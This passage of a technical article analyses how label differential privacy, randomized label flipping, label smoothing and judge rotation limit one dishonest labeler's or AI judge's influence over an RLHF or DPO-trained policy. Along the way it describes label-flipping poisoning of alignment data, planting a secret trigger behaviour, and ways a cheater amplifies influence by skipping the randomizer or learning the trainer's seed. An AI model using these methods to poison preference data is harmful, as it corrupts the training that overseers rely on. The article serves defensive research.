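# Label differential privacy, randomized labels and judge rotation as limits on one labeler's influence over a trained policy

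## How labels shape a policy and what a limit on influence would have to promise

Developers of language models usually finish training by teaching the model which answers people prefer. They collect prompts, have a model write two responses to each, and ask a labeler to pick the better one. The labeler can be a paid annotator, a user of the product, or another AI model acting as judge. Each pick is a binary preference label. Many such labels together shape the policy, which is the trained model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

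Labelers therefore have some power over the policy, and a dishonest one can abuse it. A trainer might be able to limit the damage by flipping some labels at random, training under a formal guarantee called label differential privacy, softening the labels (label smoothing), or rotating the judges. Random flipping and label differential privacy come from privacy research, which aimed to hide a person's answer rather than limit its effect. Whether any of these four measures provably limits one labeler's influence, and how much it reduces alignment quality, depends on how labels enter training and on what exactly the limit applies to.

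### From a verdict to a policy

Most work on preference labels rests on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for how good response y is as an answer to prompt x, and ties the chance of each verdict to the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, the labeler is equally likely to pick either. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of picking the better response, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Under this model even an honest labeler sometimes picks the worse response, so a single odd verdict doesn't prove dishonesty.

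Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe two ways of turning verdicts into a policy. The older one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The trainer starts from a reference model π_ref, normally one that has already learned from example answers, and fits a reward model to the labels. For each pair, with y_w the winning response and y_l the losing one, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which shrinks as the reward model scores the winner further above the loser. The trainer then looks for the policy π that maximizes

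average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model and β sets the price of moving. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this number.) The best policy has a closed form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the optimal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β).

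If dishonest labels raise the learned reward of one response by Δ relative to another, the policy's odds of giving the first response rather than the second grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β). With β = 0.1, a shift of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a shift of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. A shift that raises the reward of every response to a prompt equally has no effect, because Z(x) cancels it. The same limit on a reward model's error therefore gives a weaker limit on the policy when β is smaller.

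Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the reward model. Solving the closed form for r gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences of rewards, the awkward term Z(x) cancels, and the trainer can fit the policy to the labels directly by minimizing the average of

−log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

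DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model are both in use, and in theory they have the same optimal policy. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls DPO a standard method and notes that OpenAI's fine-tuning service supports it for the GPT-4.1 series. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) names ChatGPT and Claude as systems that pair a reward model with reinforcement learning.

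Reversing one verdict reverses the direction of a DPO training step. Let h be the expression inside σ, taken as response y₁ minus response y₂. If the label favors y₁, the step moves the model's parameters along the gradient of h with weight 1 − σ(h). If the label favors y₂, the step moves them in the opposite direction with weight σ(h). The two steps differ by exactly one gradient of h, which depends on the prompt, the responses and the current model, but not on the verdict. Jiang and colleagues call this direction the preference axis, and a labeler can choose which way the model moves along it.

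Proofs usually require a simpler model than a full neural network. They often use a linear reward, r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ is a fixed list of numerical features and θ is the list of weights to learn. Removing the last layer of a pretrained language model is one way to get φ. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that RLHF with a linear reward and DPO with a matching restriction on the policy both reduce to logistic regression. Each preference label then becomes one yes-or-no observation about the difference between two feature lists. This makes exact statements about a labeler's influence possible, but they depend on an assumption that real models satisfy only roughly.

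### What a dishonest labeler controls

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, study an attacker who works as an annotator. The attacker sees a prompt and two candidate responses and can label either one as better, but cannot alter the text. The researchers consider this the most realistic threat at the preference stage, more realistic than an adversary who inserts new examples into the data.

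A labeler who controls only verdicts can still act on a plan. They might vote honestly nearly all the time but always vote for a response that recommends a particular company. Each of those votes looks like a matter of taste. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about labelers who systematically misreport to reinforce narratives they favor. For a worst-case analysis, Zhou and colleagues assume a stronger adversary that may inspect the whole dataset and then set the labels of up to a fraction α of the examples, with α below one half. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds against a labeler who knows nothing about the other labels.

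An AI judge is also a labeler, which reads the pair, often with a written rubric, and returns a verdict. But a thousand copies of one judge model count as one labeler, because a bias or hidden aim in the weights is present in every copy. If a developer uses a single judge model throughout, one labeler supplies every label.

The privacy literature also separates the verdict from the prompt and responses. Jiang and colleagues assume an observer who already knows the prompt and both responses and wants to learn only the verdict. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) instead protects the whole record, including the prompt and responses. That broader protection would matter against a labeler who also writes prompts, but it is more than necessary against one who only votes.

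### The four measures

Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed a way to ask people questions they would rather evade. Out of the interviewer's sight, the respondent spins a spinner that lands on "true" with probability p and on "false" otherwise, then states truly or falsely, as the spinner directs, which of two groups they belong to. A single answer reveals little, but the interviewer knows p and can use it to correct the total. If a share s of respondents claim to be in the group, the estimate of the real share is (s + p − 1)/(2p − 1). This estimate is right on average but less precise than one from direct, truthful answers. Warner calculated that with p = 0.75 and an evenly split population, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 direct, truthful answers.

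Applied to preference labels, randomized response keeps each verdict with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. The parameter ε ("epsilon") sets the amount of noise, and a smaller ε means more flips. Warner's respondents add the noise themselves, whereas a trainer can also flip the labels after collecting them, which matters once a respondent might cheat. The division by 2p − 1 in Warner's formula reappears as the noise factor

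c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

by which randomized response inflates the estimation error after correction. Warner's p = 0.75 corresponds to ε ≈ 1.1 and c = 2, and his fourfold sample is c squared. The same square appears in RLHF: Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, find that n randomized labels are worth about n/c(ε)² ordinary ones. The last column below follows from that rule.

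| ε | Labels flipped | c(ε) | Labels needed to match 1,000 unflipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.10 | about 1,220 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.16 | about 4,680 |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20.0 | about 401,000 |

These figures assume that the trainer corrects for the flips. Zhou and colleagues do this by shifting and scaling every label inside the loss, much as Warner shifted and scaled the survey total. This gives a noise-corrected loss, whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the unflipped labels. Jiang and colleagues point out that flipping labels without correction biases DPO.

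Label differential privacy (label DP) is a property that a training procedure may or may not have, and randomized response is one way to get it. Chaudhuri and Hsu (2011), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Differentially Private Learning*, studied learning when only the labels are sensitive, a requirement they called label privacy; they credit an earlier result on it to a 2006 paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues. The definition now in use appears in Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one example's label, and any set S of possible results. A randomized training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-label differentially private if every such choice of D, D′ and S satisfies

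Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can contain any policies an attacker cares about, such as all those that recommend a certain bank. The second parameter, δ ("delta"), is a small probability added to the limit after multiplying by e^ε. Suppose that training on the honest label yields a policy that recommends the bank 1% of the time. With δ = 0, changing the label can raise that to at most 1.1% if ε = 0.1, 2.7% if ε = 1, and 20% if ε = 3.

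Randomized response meets the definition with δ = 0 because the probability of keeping a label is e^ε times the probability of flipping it, and no later processing of the noisy labels can increase that ratio. The trainer has to randomize each label only once and reuse the result, as Ghazi and colleagues do. If the trainer randomized the labels again on every pass through the data, the ε values would add up, so three passes at ε = 1 would guarantee only ε = 3. Another way to obtain differential privacy is to add noise to the training steps instead of the labels. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise, and it needs a δ above zero.

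As a privacy guarantee, the inequality means that someone who studies the finished model can learn little about any one label. It also means that whoever supplied the label had little influence on the model. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) focuses on this limit on influence and treats differential privacy as a general defense against an adversary who can change a small number of training items.

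Label smoothing changes the loss to put weight 1 − s on the labeler's verdict and weight s on the opposite one, without any randomness. With s = 0.1, training on one pair alone would stop once the model gave the labeler's choice a 90% chance of winning, while the ordinary loss would keep pushing that probability toward 100%.

Judge rotation means assigning items to labelers in turn or at random, so that no labeler judges everything or chooses what to judge. The closest theoretical setting is that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, where each labeler receives a predetermined set of comparisons.

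### Four promises that are easy to confuse

Researchers prove several kinds of statement that could all pass for "one labeler cannot do much". They are not interchangeable.

Label DP limits how much changing one label can alter the probability of any training outcome, including whichever outcome an attacker wants. It requires no assumptions about rewards or the honesty of the other labelers. But it doesn't limit how much the possible policies differ from each other. Training could still produce either of two very different policies, as long as changing one label barely alters the probability of each.

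A limit on distance caps how far the parameters or the policy can shift. Zhou and colleagues prove closely related bounds on the gap between the estimated weights and the true ones when an adversary has set a fraction α of the labels. If the estimate lies within some distance of the truth both with and without the dishonest labels, the two estimates lie within twice that distance of each other. Their bounds assume a linear reward and honest labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Some also require comparisons varied enough to determine every weight.

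A small distance does not imply label DP, either. If reversing one label in a deterministic training procedure moves one parameter by a millionth, the change in behavior is negligible. But anyone who inspects the parameters can tell with certainty which label was used, so the procedure violates label DP at every finite ε, for any δ below 1. An influence cap, meaning a proved upper limit on how much the policy can change when one labeler's labels are replaced with any others, may therefore be either a bound on distance or a label DP guarantee, and its size means little until the reader knows which.

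A certificate is narrower than both because it covers a single prediction. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) gives each of a classifier's predictions a number r and proves that the prediction would have been the same if up to r training labels had been different. The paper contrasts this with guarantees about fitted coefficients or average error, which could still let an adversary flip an important prediction. It gives loan and parole decisions as cases where the individual guarantee is worth having. Because r varies between predictions, a large r for one doesn't guarantee the same for another.

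The remaining promise is that a labeler gains little by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method ε-strategyproof if no labeler can raise their own expected utility by more than ε through misreporting, whatever the others report. (This ε is an amount of utility, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.) They measure utility by the labeler's own reward function and model a lie as labels drawn from some other reward function, which leaves out flips that a labeler chooses one by one after seeing the verdicts. A method can meet this definition while giving one labeler total influence. If the policy always follows one fixed labeler, that labeler has no reason to lie and nobody else's lies have any effect, so the method is perfectly strategyproof. Strategyproofness also does not restrain a labeler whose sincere preferences are harmful, since that labeler can do the damage by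 labeling truthfully.

Conversely, if no labeler can change the probability of any outcome by much, and utilities are bounded, then no labeler can gain much by lying. This argument requires a guarantee that covers everything the labeler submits, but the definition of label DP above covers only a single label.

### One label or one labeler

Suppose a dataset holds 32,000 preference labels and one labeler gave 800 of them, or 2.5%. The trainer applies label DP with ε = 1. Changing any one of the 800 labels can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e, or about 2.7. Changing all of them can multiply it by up to e^800, a number with 348 digits, because the exponents add. Since no probability exceeds 1, a bound that large puts no practical limit on the labeler's influence.

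Protecting a labeler rather than a single label requires a different definition. Zhang and colleagues compare two datasets that differ in all of one person's labels, and require the same inequality to hold between them. They call this user-level label DP, which is another name for per-labeler label DP. The ordinary per-label version is the special case in which everyone gives one label. To reach a per-labeler ε of 1 by randomized response alone, the trainer in the example would have to treat each label with ε = 1/800, which means flipping 49.97% of them and leaving the dataset's labels almost random.

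The other promises need the same check. A certificate that tolerates 50 changed labels does not protect against someone who gave 800. The corruption model of Zhou and colleagues does cover this labeler if α is at least 0.025, because it counts dishonest labels regardless of how many people gave them. Strategyproofness, as Kleine Buening and colleagues define it, already applies to whole labelers.

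A per-labeler guarantee also depends on knowing which labels come from the same labeler. If someone gives 800 labels through each of two accounts, a guarantee that treats the accounts as two people covers only half of that person's 1,600 labels at a time. The same problem arises when a developer lists two AI judges separately but both run on the same underlying model.

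## Proofs from differential privacy: the cap on one labeler and its minimum price

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* uses the definition of differential privacy to bound how far an attacker who changes k training items can lower a measurable quantity. The short proof also shows why this protection reduces accuracy.

### From the definition to a cap

Let C be the attacker's cost, a number that measures how far the trained policy is from what the attacker wants. It is never negative, and zero means complete success. Let J(D) be the average of C over the randomness of training when the labels are honest, and J(D′) the average after the attacker has changed k of them. If training satisfies label DP with δ = 0, then

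J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

Start with a single changed label. Pick any threshold a and consider all the policies whose cost exceeds a. The definition of label DP holds for every set of outcomes, including this one, so

Pr[cost > a, honest labels] ≤ e^ε · Pr[cost > a, one label changed]

The average of a nonnegative cost equals the area under the curve of Pr[cost > a] over a ≥ 0. Since the inequality holds at every a, it also holds for the areas, so J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′). Dividing by e^ε proves the case k = 1. For larger k, we change the labels one at a time. Each change can shrink the average cost by a factor of at most e^ε, so k changes can shrink it by a factor of at most e^(kε).

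Because the proof makes no assumption about how the attacker picks the labels, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The paper proves a second version for costs that are never positive: there the average cannot fall below e^(kε) · J(D). This version applies directly to policies. Take some bad outcome, such as a policy that recommends a particular bank, and let P be its probability under honest labels. Set C = −1 if the outcome occurs and C = 0 if it doesn't. Then J(D) = −P, and the bound becomes

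P′ ≤ e^(kε) · P

where P′ is the probability after the attack. The first version gives another cap, which is tighter for outcomes that are already fairly likely. Setting C = 1 whenever the bad outcome fails to occur gives 1 − P′ ≥ e^(−kε) · (1 − P). Both caps hold, so the smaller one counts.

The theorem also gives a minimum size for an attack. To multiply the probability of an outcome by τ, an attacker must change at least ln(τ)/ε labels. Raising a probability from one in a million to one half multiplies it by 500,000, which takes at least 14 changed labels at ε = 1 and at least 132 at ε = 0.1.

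### Counting labelers instead of labels

A per-label ε of 1 puts no practical limit on a labeler who supplies 50 labels, because the factor is then e^50. But the proof also works if each step changes all of one labeler's labels instead of a single label. If training satisfies per-labeler label DP, the same inequality holds with k as the number of dishonest labelers.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, prove this per-person version for federated learning, where many users train a shared model on their own devices and send only model updates to a server. The server shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed length, sums the updates, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that length. A malicious user can send any update, but after shrinking it cannot exceed the fixed length. A trainer could limit each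 labeler's total contribution to a training step and add noise in the same way.

The table uses the smaller of the two caps, with δ = 0, to show how far one dishonest labeler could raise the probability of a bad outcome.

| Per-labeler ε | Factor e^ε | Outcome at one in a million | Outcome at 1% | Outcome at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 2.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 20 | 20 in a million | 20% | 95.5% |
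| 8 | 2,981 | 0.298% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

Zhang and colleagues use ε = 3 and ε = 8 in their experiments. At ε = 8, the guarantee keeps the chance of a one-in-a-million outcome below 0.3% but puts practically no cap on a 1% outcome. This makes it useful against a specific behavior that honest training would almost never produce, such as responding to a secret trigger phrase, but nearly useless against a bias where honest training could have gone either way, such as which of two political parties the policy treats more gently.

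An attacker may simply want a worse model, and the theorem also limits how far one labeler can lower average quality. Suppose a policy trained on honest labels would win 60% of comparisons against some baseline. One dishonest labeler cannot push the expected win rate below 22% at ε = 1, or below 3% at ε = 3. These guarantees are too weak to reassure a developer. *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) uses the same theorem to derive a lower bound on the expected accuracy of decision trees.

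### What δ adds

When δ is above zero, as it is with DP-SGD, each step of the chain multiplies the probability by e^ε and adds δ, and every later step multiplies the δs that earlier steps added. Summing them gives the rule known as group privacy:

P′ ≤ e^(kε) · P + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Suppose a trainer guarantees ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 per label. The term added to the bound on an outcome's probability is 0.001% for one changed label and 1.4% for 50. For 100 labels it exceeds 100%, so the bound gives no protection even against an outcome that honest training could never produce.

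With δ = 0, an outcome that is impossible under honest labels remains impossible whatever the attacker does, but with δ above zero it can become possible. For example, a training procedure that lets one labeler dictate the policy with probability δ, and otherwise ignores all labels, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. So δ should be much smaller than the highest probability of disaster that a developer would accept.

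An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows how strongly δ can matter. They use group privacy to compute how many malicious users a classifier's prediction can withstand. If p₁ and p₂ are the average confidences in the two leading classes, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of malicious users is below

K = (1/(2ε)) · ln[(p₁(e^ε − 1) + δ)/(p₂(e^ε − 1) + δ)]

With 200 users training a model to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the largest certified number of users was about 4, at ε ≈ 0.63 and δ = 0.0029, and the model was still 97% accurate. A better model could not have helped much at those settings, because the formula gives at most 4.5 users even if the model puts all its confidence in one class. A larger ε certified fewer users because the exponent grows too fast, and a smaller ε certified fewer because the extra noise made the model unsure.

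### The price of flipping labels

The inequality in the definition also holds with the two datasets swapped. So if one dishonest labeler can raise the probability of a bad outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, one conscientious labeler can lower it by at most the same factor. Because the cap applies equally to both, a trainer who wants it must accept learning less from every labeler.

A trainer can get a per-labeler cap by applying randomized response to each of a labeler's m labels at ε/m. In the summarization setup of Zhang and colleagues, 1,800 labelers supply 50 labels each. At a per-labeler ε of 3, each label gets ε = 0.06, so the trainer flips 48.5% of them. The noise factor c is about 33, and matching the accuracy of unflipped labels takes about c², or 1,100, times as much data. By that rule, the 90,000 labels give about the same accuracy as 81 unflipped ones.

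Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound for this method. With n labelers, m labels each and d features in a linear reward, the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most of order

c(ε/m) · √(d/(nm))

multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the features. For large m, c(ε/m) is close to 2m/ε, and the whole expression grows in proportion to √m. Asking each labeler for more labels makes the estimate worse. The researchers point out how odd this is, since more data should help.

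A trainer who relies on randomized response should therefore throw most of the labels away. The next table covers the same 1,800 labelers and uses the rule that N randomized labels are worth N/c² ordinary ones. The trainer picks at random which labels to keep.

| Labels kept per labeler | Flipped at ε = 3 | Worth at ε = 3 | Flipped at ε = 8 | Worth at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 1,475 labels | 0.03% | 1,798 labels |
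| 4 | 32% | 925 labels | 12% | 4,176 labels |
| 50 | 48.5% | 81 labels | 46% | 574 labels |

The best choice is to keep one of each person's 50 labels at ε = 3 and four at ε = 8. In both cases the trainer gets a far better estimate with the same cap on each labeler, although even 4,176 is a small fraction of 90,000.

### Why noise on every label is expensive

The waste comes from adding noise to each label separately. Suppose the trainer wants a single number from the 90,000 verdicts, such as the share that went to the longer response. The standard error is about 0.17 percentage points without noise and about 5.6 points with randomized response at ε = 3 per labeler. The trainer could instead count the raw labels and add noise once, to the total. One labeler can change the total by at most 50, so the Laplace mechanism, a standard method that scales noise to the largest possible change divided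 by ε, adds an error of about 24 verdicts. That is less than 0.03 points, well below the 0.17-point sampling error.

A reward model has many weights and not just one total, but the same gap appears. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, compare two settings for per-label guarantees. In the local setting the trainer sees only labels that are already noisy. In the central setting the trainer sees the raw labels and adds noise during estimation. For N labels, the extra error is of order

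- √(d/N)/(e^ε − 1) in the local setting
- poly(d)/(εN) in the central setting, where poly(d) is some power of the number of features

The error added by privacy falls in proportion to N in the central setting, but only to the square root of N in the local setting. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that no estimator in the local setting can improve on the local rate by more than a constant factor, provided that features and weights are bounded. In that setting, this limit applies to any method that hides each label from the trainer, not only to randomized response.

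For guarantees that cover whole labelers, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of every possible method, including those that see the raw labels:

error ≥ order of d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · n · ε)

The first term is sampling error, which a trainer would face without any cap. The second is the error the cap adds. Dividing the second by the first gives 1/(ε√(nd)). With 1,800 labelers, 1,000 features and ε = 3, and ignoring constants, the added error is about 0.025% of the sampling error. Judging by this bound alone, a strict cap on each labeler could add almost no error in a large pool.

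Nobody has shown that capping one labeler's influence adds no error. The best method in the same paper adds noise to the training steps, and the privacy term in its proved error is d times larger than the one in the lower bound, where d is the number of features. The researchers list this gap, a factor of 1,000 for 1,000 features, among the limitations of their work. Their proof also assumes a convex loss with a linear reward. The minimum error the cap adds for a pool of a given size lies somewhere between these two bounds.

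### How much a pool can teach

When δ = 0, a counting argument called a packing argument gives another lower bound, which does not shrink as labelers supply more labels.

Suppose there are M different policies that a developer might want, far enough apart that no trained policy counts as a match for two of them. Suppose also that for each target i there is some set of labels D_i that makes training land on that target with probability at least one half. Now fix one dataset D₀ with the same prompts and responses. Any D_i differs from D₀ in the labels of at most n labelers, the whole pool. The group rule then says that training on D₀ lands on target i with probability at least e^(−nε)/2. This holds for every target at once. Since the targets don't overlap, their probabilities under D₀ cannot sum to more than 1, so

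M · e^(−nε)/2 ≤ 1, which means M ≤ 2e^(nε)

The whole pool of n labelers can convey at most 1 + 1.44 · nε bits. For 40 labelers at ε = 1, that is about 59 bits, which lets them jointly choose among no more than about 2⁵⁹ policies. Without the cap, 800 verdicts from each of them could in principle carry 32,000 bits.

As an alignment example, suppose that training a good policy requires settling a list of independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether to answer briefly, volunteer medical warnings or correct a user's false premise. If the entire list must be right at least half the time, forty labelers at ε = 1 cannot settle more than 58 questions. Settling 1,000 to the same standard would take at least 693 labelers at ε = 1, even if they were all honest, unanimous and tireless. Going beyond these limits requires more labelers or a larger ε. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues falls to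 zero as m grows, so the packing bound is stricter for a small pool whose members each label a great deal.

The argument fails for all practical values of δ. With 40 labelers at ε = 1, the added term in the group rule is δ times about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The argument works only if that product stays below one half, so a δ of 0.00001 is far too large. This is one reason methods with a positive δ can be more accurate, though they give the weaker protection against rare outcomes described above.

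### What the price becomes after KL-regularized training

The results so far concern the reward weights, but a developer cares about the policy. Wu and colleagues measure how far a policy falls short of the best possible value of the KL-regularized objective, which is average reward minus the KL penalty. For N labels that each pass through randomized response, and for ε up to 1, they prove that the shortfall of their method is at most of order

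1/[(e^ε − 1)² · N]

They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on ε and N, which holds for any method in the local setting once N is large enough. Both bounds grow as the penalty β for moving away from the reference model shrinks, and they depend on how well the reference model's responses cover those of the best policy.

Earlier work that left the KL penalty out of its measure of quality found a shortfall of order 1/[(e^ε − 1)√N]. The newer bound shrinks faster as N grows because the penalty makes the objective curve around its maximum, so a small error in the policy lowers the objective by only about the square of that error. The noise factor is squared too, so it still takes c² times as many noisy labels to match the quality reached with clean ones. KL regularization therefore does not reduce the factor of 1,100 for randomized response.

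KL regularization provides some protection of its own. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies the policy that exactly maximizes the KL-regularized objective, with no added noise. If one label can change any response's estimated reward by at most Δ, it changes the term exp(r/β) in the policy's closed form by a factor of at most e^(Δ/β), and the normalizing sum by at most the same factor. A single response sampled from the policy therefore satisfies label DP with ε = 2Δ/β.

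For a linear reward with weights of length at most B, and comparisons that cover all d feature directions well, they derive

ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) · k₁ · d/(N · β)

per label, where k₁ is a constant that is larger when coverage is worse. Since the features do not change when the labels do, the exponents of one labeler's m labels simply add up, and m/N is 1/n if everyone gives equally many. With B = 1, k₁ = 1, d = 100 and β = 0.1, the per-labeler exponent comes to about 16,800/n. That is 419 for a pool of 40 and 9.3 for a pool of 1,800. Bringing it down to 3 would take about 5,600 labelers.

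Zhang, Shi and colleagues warn that the privacy guarantee weakens with use, to Tε for someone who sees T responses. The limit on one labeler's influence doesn't weaken this way. It caps the probability of a bad response each time the policy answers, so the expected number of bad responses among a million also grows by at most the same factor. However, the result requires the exact optimum of the objective, which nobody can compute for a language model, and any mismatch between the real and the ideal policy loosens the bound. A small β, which makes the policy sharper, loosens it too.

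### Conditions for the guarantee

All of these caps cover only labels. Labelers who write their own prompts, choose which pairs to judge or skip pairs they dislike also influence training in ways that label DP does not limit.

The trainer also has to enforce the limits on each contribution. Randomizing every label with ε/50 gives a per-labeler ε only if no labeler supplies more than 50 labels, and adding noise to the training steps works only if the trainer shrinks oversized contributions. Xie and colleagues state that their per-user guarantee assumes a trusted server that shrinks contributions and adds the noise without interference from any user.

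When dishonest labelers work together, their ε values add. Three of them at ε = 3 can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e⁹, or about 8,100. At ε = 8, the theorem does not rule out two labelers turning a one-in-a-million outcome into a near certainty. A developer who expects groups of up to five and wants a factor of at most 20 for the whole group has to set the per-labeler ε at about 0.6 and collect the additional data that this smaller ε requires.

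Keeping the random draws secret is just as important. The attacker in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* may know the entire training set, the algorithm and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise the trainer actually draws. If a labeler learned the seed of the trainer's random number generator beforehand, they could work out which of their verdicts the trainer would flip and submit the opposite verdict for those. The flips would then not protect against that labeler.

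The last condition is easy to break by accident. Once a private reward model exists, a developer can use it in any way without weakening the guarantee, as long as the raw labels play no further part. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* builds its method on this property and notes that using the same preferences again to train the policy means splitting either the data or the privacy budget. Ordinary model selection can also reuse the raw labels. If a developer trains ten policies at ε = 3 and keeps the one that agrees best with the raw labels, the ten runs add up to ε = 30 under the basic rule, and the final choice has no guarantee. The developer can keep the exponents of training and selection from adding by using different labelers for each stage and making the selection private too, so that each person influences only one stage.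 Setting aside labels from the same people isn't enough, because a dishonest labeler could still influence both stages.

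## Proofs about flipped and smoothed labels: who adds the noise and what it leaves untouched

Label DP limits how much a labeler can change the probability of an outcome, but it does not make their votes count for less on average. If the trainer flips labels at random and then corrects for the flips, a dishonest labeler shifts the expected result exactly as far as they would without flipping. The shift can be much larger if the labeler flips the labels instead.

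### Noise hides a labeler's pull without shrinking it

Suppose a trainer collects 10,000 labels to choose between two styles of answer, A and B. Honest labelers pick A 60% of the time. One labeler supplies 500 of the labels (5%) and always votes for B. The other 9,500 labels contain about 5,700 votes for A, so A's measured share is 57% instead of 60%.

If the trainer now applies randomized response with ε = 1, 26.9% of all labels flip. A's share of the noisy labels is about 53.2%, which Warner's correction restores to 57%. The dishonest labeler still lowers A's estimated share by three points on average. Only the standard error changes, rising from 0.5 to 1.1 points.

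The correction counts a noisy vote for A as 1.58 votes for A and a noisy vote for B as −0.58. When the dishonest labeler votes for B, the label has a 73.1% chance of staying B and a 26.9% chance of becoming A. On average, the corrected vote adds zero to A's total, just as an unflipped vote for B would.

This is consistent with the e^(kε) bound, because label DP works by making the noise large compared with the labeler's pull on the average. For a per-labeler ε of 1, the trainer would need ε = 1/500 on each label. The labeler's 500 votes could still move the average by up to five points, but the standard error would be about 500 points. That much noise would make the shift impossible to exploit, but it would also make the estimate useless.

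The overall share also doesn't show how the votes are distributed across topics. Suppose all 500 of the labeler's votes concern one company that nobody else judges. A's estimated support on that topic averages 0%, with or without flipping. At ε = 1, flipping adds only a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points. A labeler with 5% of the data therefore fully controls the topic, because random flipping, however frequent, can't supply the missing opposing votes.

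### When the labeler runs the randomizer

Some modern systems randomize answers on the respondent's side, as Warner's survey did. A program on the user's device randomizes the answer before sending it, so the company never sees the true one. A dishonest labeler in such a system can skip the randomizer and submit B every time.

The trainer, unaware of this, applies the usual correction. Each of the 500 votes now counts as −0.58 instead of averaging zero, so A's estimated share falls to 54.1%, a drop of 5.9 points instead of three. To turn A's 60% majority into a minority, a labeler needs to control about 16.7% of the labels if the trainer does the flipping, but only about 8.5% if the labeler can skip it.

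More noise gives more privacy, but it also gives a cheating labeler more power. At ε = 0.1, a noisy vote for B counts as −9.5, so the labeler with 5% of the labels lowers A's estimated share to about 9.5%.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) proved in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that a better estimator cannot fix this. In their setting, m of n people cheat. Cheaters who lie about their answers but run the randomizer properly can shift the result by about m/n, while cheaters who send whatever messages they like can shift it by about m/(εn) when ε is small. The proof covers every protocol in which each person randomizes their own answer and the collector doesn't adapt its questions to earlier replies.

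Their proof for yes-or-no data has two steps. First, anyone can reproduce any private way of reporting one bit by running randomized response and then processing its output. An attack on randomized response therefore works against all the alternatives. Second, the attack picks m people at random and has them all report +1, where answers are either +1 or −1. From the messages alone, the collector cannot reliably tell an evenly split population under this attack from an honest population whose average answer is

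c(ε) · (m/n + √(2 ln 6 / n))

This holds when there are at least 931 people and at most one in eight of them cheat. Since the two situations produce such similar messages, any estimator must make a large error in at least one of them. For questions with d possible answers, the damage can grow by roughly another factor of √d, which would matter if labelers chose the best of many responses.

Cheu and colleagues recommend that operators worried about manipulation enforce honest randomization, for instance with software that proves it ran correctly. Another option is cryptography that simulates a trusted collector. In preference training, the trainer can more simply collect the raw verdicts and apply the random flips itself. The labelers then have no privacy from the trainer, but a developer who only wants to limit influence doesn't need that privacy.

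### The order of noise and corruption in preference training

Zhou and colleagues apply this distinction to RLHF and DPO. In their first setting, an adversary changes at most a fraction α of the labels, and each label then goes through randomized response. In the second, randomized response comes first and the adversary changes labels afterwards. The trainer uses the same noise-corrected loss in both settings, without needing to know which one applies.

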